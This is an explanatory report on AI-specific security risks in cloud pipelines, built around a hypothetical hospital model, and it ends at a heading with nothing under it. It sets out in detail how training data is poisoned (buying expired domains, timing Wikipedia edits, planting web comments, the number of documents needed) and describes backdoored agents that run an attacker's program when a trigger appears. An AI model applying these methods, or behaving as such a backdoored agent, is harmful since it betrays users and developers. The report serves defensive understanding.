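# AI-specific risks in cloud infrastructure and data pipelines, and how they are governed

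## How AI systems are built and run in the cloud

Cloud computing is the renting of computers, storage and software over a network, and most organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it. Automated programs collect, clean and deliver the data their models learn from, and both the data and the finished models are kept on machines that someone else owns. This exposes them to attacks that ordinary business software does not face, or faces only partly. Attackers may tamper with the data a model learns from (data poisoning), copy the learned numbers that make up the model (exposure of its weights), or gain control of a tool or file used to build and deliver it (pipeline compromise). Contracts between cloud companies and their customers, security standards and AI laws each govern some of these risks.

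### What renting computing means

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives the standard definition, in which a cloud provider keeps a shared pool of servers, storage and networks. Customers use the pool over the network whenever they like, with little or no human contact, and pay for their metered use. The provider assigns the same physical equipment to different customers as demand shifts, so unrelated customers, called tenants, may have work running on the same machine. A tenant can often choose the country or data centre but generally does not know exactly where its data are stored.

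How much a tenant controls depends on what it rents. Mell and Grance distinguish three service models. With infrastructure as a service, the tenant gets bare processing and storage and runs its own operating system and programs. With platform as a service, it controls its programs and perhaps some settings, while the provider runs the operating system. With software as a service, it uses a finished application and can change little beyond its own preferences. For AI, these roughly correspond to renting a machine full of AI chips, using a managed training service, and sending questions to somebody else's model. Provider and customer divide security duties under an arrangement known as shared responsibility, and the provider takes on more of them as the tenant controls less.

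### The layers of an AI cloud

Large AI models need graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is a common one. The cloud provider's software divides physical machines into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. According to *LLM training without a parallel file system* (2025), a virtual machine with eight H100s costs 22.55 times as much as an ordinary 96-core one at list prices on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. GPUs don't speed up text cleaning nearly that much, so developers clean the text on cheaper machines before training. A dataset therefore passes through at least two groups of computers and the storage between them.

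Most programs on these machines run inside containers. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) defines an image as a package with all the files a program needs, and a container as a running copy of an image. Developers keep images in a registry, where others can fetch them. A scheduling program called an orchestrator pulls images from the registry, picks machines with spare capacity to run them, and restarts containers when a machine fails. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, the kernel, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. Operators replace containers instead of repairing them, so any data worth keeping must be stored outside the container.

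AI systems keep much of their data, including datasets, model weights and model outputs, in object storage. This service stores files of any size under a name in a "bucket" and sends them over the network to any caller with permission. Amazon's S3 is the best-known example.

The identity and access management layer decides which people and programs may use a service by checking their credentials (passwords, keys and tokens). A training job, for example, needs credentials to read its dataset and write its results. A credential works for anyone who holds it, including an attacker. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025) cites a 2023 report by the security company Orca Security, which found that attackers took two minutes to use Amazon cloud keys left exposed on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

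A logging service records what people and programs did, and investigators depend on those records after an incident. Two other layers are closer to the user. Model-serving software loads the weights into the chips' memory and performs inference, which means computing answers to requests. A gateway receives each request first, checks the caller's key, counts usage and forwards the request to the model-serving software.

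Security engineers classify problems in any of these layers by which of three properties they harm. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that it works when they need it. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, notes that a flaw in a container's isolation and a badly configured logging service need different fixes, but either can damage all three properties of an AI workload.

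### The companies involved

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest providers, are known as hyperscalers. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips; Brackett names CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius. The two groups are also each other's customers. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Google made a deal to use CoreWeave's machines to supply computing to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A customer's work can therefore run on hardware owned by a company the customer has no contract with. Brackett adds that neoclouds have no long record of security and reliability, and that when chips are scarce, customers may take whatever capacity is available without asking about security. Both points are plausible, but she infers them from the structure of the market and does not compare the number of incidents at neoclouds with the number elsewhere.

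Model hubs distribute models the way code-sharing sites distribute software. The largest, Hugging Face, lets anyone publish a model's files for others to download. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of language-model training, took all its open models from Hugging Face. None of the downloads required the owner's approval. The study recorded a hash for each one, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version. This matters because the files under a given name on a hub can change.

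Inference companies run models on their own or rented chips and sell the outputs. Hyperscalers do this too. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude models. Companies' roles also overlap in other ways. Google is both a cloud provider and a model developer, and Hugging Face runs its hub and trains its own models on machines it rents from Amazon.

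### One model from data to retirement

In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) divide the life of a language model into 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application. They start a new stage wherever there is a change in what is exposed, who can access it, or how. They built the scheme from earlier literature and have not tested it against incident data, but those three questions are useful at every stage. The Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face have published enough about their work to answer many of them. The Allen Institute released its Olmo 3 models with nearly everything that went into them.

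**Data.** To train Olmo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) started with a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from crawled web pages and scientific PDFs, and chose a mix of about 6 trillion for the first stage of training. The artefact at this point is the dataset, which is usually kept in object storage. The data team and its cleaning programs can read and change it. Anyone who publishes a page that the crawler will visit can also change it indirectly, without any credentials.

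Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, little by little until the model predicts the next token well. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on this for their 32-billion-weight model, first on 512 H100 chips and then on 1,024. They put the cost of the whole 56-day run, including later stages, at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the research that produced the training recipe.

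Long training runs crash, so developers regularly save the model's weights in a file called a checkpoint. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a run in which the software wrote a checkpoint to the training machine's own disk every two hours, copied it to S3 and deleted the local file once the copy was safe. Hugging Face's release post for the model, *SmolLM3*, reports 24 days of training on 384 H100s. That comes to nearly 300 checkpoints, each a usable version of the model at a different point in training. Each new checkpoint also started an automatic evaluation job on the cluster, so the evaluation software needed to read the weights too.

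Checkpoints can also become unavailable without an attack. On the last day of an earlier training run, for the code-writing model StarCoder, Hugging Face discovered that a delete command left over from old speed tests had wiped the entire checkpoint folder. It had a copy from the day before, so it had to repeat only one day of training.

**Fine-tuning.** Developers then train the model further on smaller and more carefully chosen data. Ettinger and colleagues did this in three steps over about nine days. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally worked on practice problems that rewarded it for good answers. Each step adds a dataset and a new set of weights. Batzolis and colleagues treat imitation and preference training as separate stages because different people could corrupt them, namely whoever prepares the example answers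 for the first and whoever ranks answers for the second.

**Storage and distribution.** The finished weights go to a private bucket or a model hub, and the serving software goes into a container image in a registry. Anyone can read a public copy on a hub, but only the owner's account and the hub's operator can change it. Developers of open-weight models publish the final weights, while developers of fully open models such as Olmo 3 also publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run and alter their copy but usually cannot inspect its training data.

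**Serving.** The serving machines hold the weights in memory, and users with valid keys reach the model through the gateway. Many systems add a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents from which the software picks passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Anyone who can edit the store can change the answers immediately, without retraining the model. Users can influence the model more slowly, because developers often use their ratings and conversations in the next round of training. Batzolis and colleagues point out that hostile feedback can travel this way from the last layer back to the first.

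**Retirement.** After a model is retired, someone may still be able to extract data from its weights, use forgotten keys to access the gateway, or register its abandoned name on a hub. Batzolis and colleagues found that few of the earlier frameworks they reviewed explicitly cover this stage.

### A hospital company's model

A hypothetical company that runs several hospitals wants a model to draft discharge letters and answer staff questions about treatment guidelines. Hugging Face lists regulated and high-stakes work as a good reason for a company to control its own model, since the company may have to prove to regulators what went into it. Training a model from scratch would cost too much, so the company takes an open-weight model from a hub and fine-tunes it on past letters. It rents the chips from a neocloud, keeps its records in object storage at a hyperscaler and serves the fine-tuned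 model to its wards through a gateway.

| Artefact | Where it lies | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Model hub, then the company's bucket | Anyone can read the hub copy; the developer's account and the hub's operator can change it |
| Patient records and the fine-tuning set made from them | Bucket at the hyperscaler | The data team, the cleaning programs, and anyone who obtains their credentials |
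| Checkpoints and fine-tuned weights | Disks at the neocloud, then the company's bucket | The company's engineers, the training job, and some of the neocloud's administrators |
| Container image | Public registry for the base, private registry for the finished image | Outside maintainers of the base image and its libraries; the company's build system |
| Retrieval store of guidelines | Database at the hyperscaler | Staff who add documents, and the serving software |
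| Gateway keys | Ward applications and their configuration files | Application developers, and anyone who finds a key in code or logs |

Five outside parties contribute to this small system: the original developer, the hub, the neocloud, the hyperscaler, and the volunteers or firms who maintain the base image. The hospital company has contracts with two or perhaps three of them.

### When a risk is specific to AI

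The hospital company shares many of its risks with any business that rents computers. As a working test, a risk is specific to AI if it depends on a system learning its behaviour from data, on the model's value lying in one file that someone can copy, or on a step that exists only in AI pipelines.

In an ordinary theft, someone gets into the bucket and copies the table of patients' names and addresses. This harms the patients, and would harm them just as much if the company had never trained a model. The right defences are access rules, encryption and monitoring, which security teams have used for decades. The theft therefore fails all three parts of the test, even though the company uses AI and the bucket also holds training data.

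Suppose the intruder leaves the table alone and instead alters some of the old discharge letters before fine-tuning, so that the model learns to recommend a wrong dose in certain cases. Nothing is missing and no program code has changed. The harm arises only because the model learns its behaviour from those letters. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) compares seven components of AI data with existing security practice and reaches a similar division. It finds that established controls could handle many of the risks, but that at least two are exceptions, namely poisoned training data and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Encryption and access rules do not check whether the contents of a record that arrived through proper channels are true.

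Weight theft is not one of Sherman's two exceptions, and the second part of the test is the most open to dispute. Customer databases, films and source code are also copyable files, so the difference is one of degree. Producing the larger Olmo 3 model took 56 days on a thousand chips, yet its 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fill about 64 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. Anyone who has such a file can run the model without the owner's gateway, logs or usage limits. Olmo 3's developers intended this when they gave the weights away. If a company keeps its weights private, one copy can undo every control that depended on customers going through the gateway.

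The third part covers steps such as downloading weights from a hub, merging checkpoints or filling a retrieval store. Ordinary software teams also download other people's work, but they can review source code line by line, whereas nobody can tell what a model will do by reading a list of 32 billion weights.

The test sorts risks by what makes the harm possible, which is often different from how the attacker got in. Someone with a single stolen credential for the hospital company's bucket might copy the patient table, rewrite the training letters and take the fine-tuned weights. The break-in and the copying of the patient table are ordinary security problems, but the other two harms are specific to AI, and changing the credential afterwards would not undo either of them.

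## Data poisoning

Data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model learns from or retrieves, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The altered discharge letters in the hospital company's bucket are an example because someone changed them deliberately. A scanning error that turns 5 milligrams into 50 may be just as dangerous, but it is not poisoning because nobody intended it. Bias is an unintended skew in the data, such as a shortage of records from one group of patients.

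In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while it is working, such as an email. This does not change the model's weights, and the effect normally ends once the text is gone. An attacker who can write to the model file can also edit the weights directly, whereas poisoning the training data requires no access to the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes direct weight editing separately from poisoning.

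Attackers can poison training data to reduce a model's overall performance, for example by swapping the labels on many examples. This usually takes a lot of poisoned data, because neural networks tolerate a good deal of random error, and the damage shows up on ordinary tests. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case in which an image model recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but mistook those with a small yellow square for speed limit signs. Other attacks use no trigger but affect only one subject, such as which of two car brands a model recommends.

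The stage at which the poison enters also matters:

- **Pretraining data** come mostly from the web, so almost anyone can contribute, but the poison has to survive the developer's cleaning programs and all the training that follows.
- **Fine-tuning data** are harder to reach, since they usually come from staff, contractors or the company's own records. The sets are much smaller and less training follows.
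- **Retrieval stores** involve no training, so deleting a planted document removes its effect. If the document contains instructions and not just false facts, the attack is also a prompt injection. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data.

### Why a model learns a rare trigger

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. If n of the N training examples are poisoned, then

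average loss = (1/N) × (sum of losses on the N − n clean examples + sum of losses on the n poisoned examples).

Training adjusts a model's weights after each small batch of examples. If the trigger is a string that never occurs in the clean examples, and the same kind of output follows it in every poisoned one, each poisoned example pushes the weights towards producing the attacker's output after the trigger. The clean examples don't counteract this because none of them contains the trigger. Training can therefore reduce the error on both the clean and the poisoned examples, and the model still answers ordinary questions as well as before because they don't contain the trigger either.

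This also suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share. Doubling the clean data halves n/N, but each of the n poisoned examples still nudges the weights. The argument is incomplete because training on clean data also moves the weights and may gradually weaken the association. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

### Changing the web pages behind a dataset

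For years researchers assumed that an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone could do it. Many large image datasets are only lists of web links with captions, and everyone who uses one downloads the images afresh. If the domain name behind a link expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who later download from it see different things.

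"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports the price of expired domains in ten datasets. Buying enough of these domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the 400 million images it lists, would have cost at most $60 a year. To see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought a few domains from each, served no images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

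They then trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent. The model misclassified the chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60 percent of cases. In a separate test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. They assumed a budget of $1,000 for these tests because the attacker needs pictures with suitable captions, not just the cheapest ones.

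Attackers can poison Wikipedia data by a different method, timing their edits to enter the snapshots that developers train on. Wikipedia takes these snapshots twice a month and copies articles in a predictable order. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none. The only domain that matched the pattern belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. The search could not have detected poison that was on a page from the start.

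*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies public comment sections, which an attacker can use without buying domains. The researchers worked with pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced existing comments with short planted ones and ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Olmo 3. They found comments on 3.4 percent of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 percent of all pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 data.

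At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset must post on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, though they say bot defences on real sites could make it harder. They also tested only one cleaning pipeline. Paid advertisements do not help an attacker, because the crawler's saved copy of the page does not include their text.

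### How many poisoned documents it takes

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work measured the amount of poison an attacker needed as a share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. For a large model that is a great deal of text, so size seemed to offer some protection.

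Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every size of model with 250.

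The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The shares are then:

- smallest model: 600 million × 20 = 12 billion training tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.0035 percent, or one token in about 29,000;
- largest model: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion training tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.00016 percent, or one token in about 619,000.

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, and the attack worked about equally well. If the same number of poisoned documents were enough for Olmo 3, whose first stage of training used about 6 trillion tokens, one token in 14 million would be poisoned. This extrapolates well beyond what Souly and colleagues tested.

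The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service.

Later experiments mostly support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 were enough to make fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion weights comply with harmful requests, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 10,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden tool call, an unrequested action in another program, in a 4-billion-weight model.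 No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common at around 1,000. Without enough clean examples, the model misbehaved all the time, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

More complicated triggers require more poisoned data too. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear together. Some runs failed to reach the target accuracy within 10,000 examples when the trigger had nine strings, and most failed when it had ten.

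In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted the most serious behaviour in these experiments, a backdoor that made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent, or about half a million documents, was poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary folder name containing the word "anthropic", the 4-billion-weight agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts. The figure was 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it. Counting one success in 32 attempts overstates the attacker's chance on any single attempt, but it is a reasonable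 measure for an agent that meets the same trigger many times.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, using the rare string. In a single training run, the agent then issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. This effect was weak, even though they used ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish. The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, so citing it as the number needed for any backdoor goes beyond the evidence.

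| Experiment | Stage | Planted behaviour | Amount of poison and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents worked, 100 did not |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests | Success rose sharply above about 50 examples |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | None below 750 examples, common from about 1,000 |
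| Hu and colleagues, rare-string trigger | Pretraining | Running the attacker's program | About 500,000 documents: 10.5% of prompts; 2,500 documents: 1.4% |

Medical falsehoods in training data can do harm without a trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, and the model became more likely to repeat harmful medical errors. It still scored as well as an unpoisoned model on the usual medical benchmarks. This may be the most relevant result for the hospital company, which would probably use such scores to choose its base model.

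### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through safety training, so they could not say whether the backdoors would reach users. They found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. After pretraining, their agents went through three clean stages: imitation of good examples, preference training on safety data, and practice on command-line tasks. For the 4-billion-weight model with the folder-name trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage, 91.3 percent after the second and 92.7 percent after the third. Larger models retained the backdoor better, even though all three model sizes were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. After all three stages, the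 success rate was 13.1 percent for the smallest model, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest.

In other experiments, by contrast, later training on clean data weakened or switched off the effects of poisoning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests until clean preference training switched it off. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, for example Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest model's preference for the attacker's favourite rose by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that rise remained after clean fine-tuning. In these experiments, larger models lost more of the planted preference than smaller ones.

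The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Hu and colleagues and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* both used clean preference data from the same public collection, which teaches models to avoid harmful answers. Avoiding harmful answers is nearly the opposite of complying with harmful requests, but it has little to do with running a command after seeing a folder name. Later training may remove a planted behaviour mainly when it happens to cover something similar. This explanation would fit most of the results, but none of the experiments was designed to test it, and it does not obviously explain why the preference for Boeing faded.

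The attack's success also depends on how the poisoned documents are written. For the 4-billion-weight model with the folder-name trigger, Hu and colleagues found a success rate of 3.2 percent when the documents showed the behaviour in a sample conversation, and 92.7 percent when they stated the rule as a plain fact, in the style of a manual or a programmer's note. They suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of replying more easily than a belief.

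All the models in these experiments were far smaller than the leading commercial models. The largest model pretrained on poisoned data had 13 billion weights, and its backdoor only produced gibberish. The backdoor that ran an attacker's program was in a model with 4 billion weights. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose steadily with model size in their tests. However, they tested only three sizes, which is weak evidence for a trend. Commercial developers also often add a stage of training on selected high-quality data, and its effect on poisoning is unknown.

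### How poison gets through the cloud

An attacker with a stolen credential for the hospital company's bucket can rewrite training files directly. Ordinary security works quite well against this. The company can limit who may write to the bucket, keep old versions of files, and detect changes by comparing each file's hash with the one it recorded when the file arrived.

Hashes also stop split-view poisoning if the people who compile the list of links publish one for each picture. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets they studied adopted such checks. But harmless changes also make a picture fail the check. Carlini's team counted some 175 million pictures in LAION-400M that had changed within months of its release, apparently mostly for innocent reasons such as resizing. A user who rejected every mismatch would lose over two fifths of the dataset. Three datasets released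 after the paper first came out had no hashes.

Neither measure helps if the data were poisoned before they arrived. Suppose the hospital company pays an outside supplier for 20,000 example letters, and one of the supplier's writers has slipped a wrong dose into 300 of them. The supplier signs the file and sends it over an encrypted connection. The company's software checks the signature, stores the file in an encrypted bucket and lets only the training job read it. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the letters, the signature proves who sent them, and the access rules work as intended, but none of these controls compares the doses with a medical reference. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route into fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied its feasibility much less than that of web poisoning.

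The same goes for web comments, public datasets on a hub, and user conversations that a developer reuses for training. In each case, the poisoner uses a channel that the developer deliberately left open. A dataset file can also carry code that runs when someone opens it, but that attacks the pipeline rather than what the model learns. If the poisoned model is a popular base model, companies that fine-tune it may inherit the backdoor.

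In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance issued jointly with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, which is a gradual mismatch between training data and the world. It recommends reliable sources, provenance records, hashes, digital signatures, encryption and access controls, and it discusses both of the attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. Most of these measures protect well against someone who changes data after a trusted party has approved them. For data that were bad from the beginning, the guidance relies on provenance, supplier assurances and screening for anomalies. A company that finds 300 bad letters can use provenance records to trace them to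 their supplier and remove the rest, but whether it finds any depends on the screening.

### Filtering the data

Developers already filter out most of what they crawl, but for reasons that have little to do with poisoning. In the test by Graf and colleagues, 7.2 percent of pages with natural comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters assess each page as a whole and cannot separate an article from the comments beneath it.

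A filter aimed at poison would have to catch nearly all of it. Suppose an attacker gets 2,500 gibberish documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used into a crawl. The developer would have to remove 96 percent of them, without knowing the trigger, to get down to 100, the number that was too small to work for Souly and colleagues. Gibberish is easier to spot than the documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues, which read like ordinary technical writing. The folder-name trigger also contained no unusual strings.

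Some developers have another model rewrite their training text, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes this as a defence. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed odd strings, including those used in gibberish attacks, but the meaning of about two thirds of planted false claims survived. This weakens their estimate of how many web pages an attacker would need, because they took the target of 250 documents from the gibberish experiment. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while their planted comments were natural questions and answers of fewer than 40 words. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor.

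More targeted measures look less burdensome. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip comments before cleaning the text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare snapshots of the same page for sudden additions. Stripping comments would also remove some useful text, since people answer each other's questions there. A company that fine-tunes on 20,000 letters has better options than one that trains on the whole web. It can have a pharmacist check a sample or automatically compare every dose with a formulary.

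### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A company that downloads a model without its training data may want to examine the weights instead, but the usual tests won't reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines small add-on files that adapt a model to a task. Accuracy on clean tests stayed between 94.5 and 96.8 percent regardless of the amount of poisoned data, so the tests could not distinguish an add-on with a fully working backdoor from a clean one.

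The largest public effort to improve backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. In weight analysis, a program looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. In trigger inversion, a program searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. This was probably the more successful method, especially as the models in the tests grew, but it takes far more computing.

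Backdoor triggers are especially hard to find in language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and a trigger need not be a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks triggered by a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or even by fine-tuning the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs to large language models, and subtle triggers such as abstract ideas, make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. They also found that models develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, so detecting a trojan does not prove that anyone attacked the model. Even when a tester finds a backdoor, nobody can yet be certain of removing it while leaving the rest of the model intact.

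In February 2026, Microsoft announced research towards a practical scanner for backdoors in open-weight language models, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on models memorising their poisoned examples, so the trigger may appear when a tester lets the model write freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of that premise on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter fans. Only one of 512 free-written samples had anything to do with the backdoor. This is a poor result for the premise, but the test was hard because the trigger was a manner of speaking, not a fixed string that the model could memorise.

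Other researchers look for backdoors in a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor. The researchers also knew the triggers beforehand, whereas a company examining a downloaded model would not.

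Hu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring what a deployed agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command before it can do damage, and the software around it can block unknown commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones, or run everything in an isolated environment. The chain of detectors in *SilentCall* caught every malicious tool call in a test of 10,007 cases and added about half a second per call. It also raised false alarms on 1.73 percent of harmless calls, which would mean about 170 alarms a day to review for an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day. Such checks work better on commands than on prose. A wrong dose in a discharge letter looks like any other sentence, so the hospital company would still need a clinician, or a program with a reliable list of doses, to read the letter before it goes out.

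## Exposure of model weights

Weight exposure means that someone unauthorised can read or copy a model's weights. Suppose an engineer at the hospital company accidentally makes the bucket with the fine-tuned weights public on a Friday, and a colleague corrects the setting on Monday. The weights were exposed for three days even if nobody found them, but they were stolen only if someone copied the file. The company may never know whether anyone did, because some storage services, such as Amazon S3, don't log individual downloads unless the customer turns that on.

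An open release differs from other exposures of model weights because the owner chooses it. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, wanted people to copy Olmo 3. Once a model is public, there is no point in keeping one copy secret, but users still need to know that nobody has altered their copy.

Outsiders can also misuse a model without getting its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case that came to light in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

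### Why weights are unlike most secrets

Most of a developer's spending on a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computers and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of sixteen H100 chips, which would cost $32 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour that Olmo 3's developers assumed.

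Copying a model's weights does not copy the safeguards around the service. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes separate models that read Claude Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons. A thief wouldn't run those models. The stolen model would keep the refusals it learned in training, but the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, which Anthropic expects to be easy.

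Nobody can recall a copied weights file, whereas a company can change a leaked password. Someone may also be able to extract parts of old discharge letters from the hospital company's fine-tuned weights.

A terabyte of weights is too large for anyone to memorise, which helps defenders. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, though, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. RAND points out that most people who work with a model don't need to read the full weights. They can use software that runs the model without giving them the file.

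### Where the copies are

A working model's weights exist in many copies. The SmolLM3 training run produced nearly 300 checkpoints, and the last of them were almost as valuable as the finished model. The training job, the evaluation jobs and the engineers who fix crashes can usually read the checkpoint bucket. So can any administrator with the power to grant permissions. Encrypting the bucket protects against someone who steals a disk, but storage services normally decrypt files automatically for any account with permission to read them, even if the account has been stolen.

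Each group of serving machines loads its own complete copy of the weights, so a busy service may have hundreds of copies. The chips need the weights in readable form to compute with them. On an ordinary server, an intruder with administrator rights can therefore read them from memory, and another tenant who escapes from a container on the same machine might be able to as well. Backups add more copies, which are often kept after the model is retired, and the backup program's account can typically read everything it backs up.

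Some copies of model weights are on other companies' machines. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are available on Amazon's Bedrock, so Anthropic's security depends partly on its partners. Anthropic requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, protection against insiders, and code review by more than one person. The hospital company can ask its neocloud for the same controls, but as a small customer it may have to accept the standard contract.

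### RAND's five security levels

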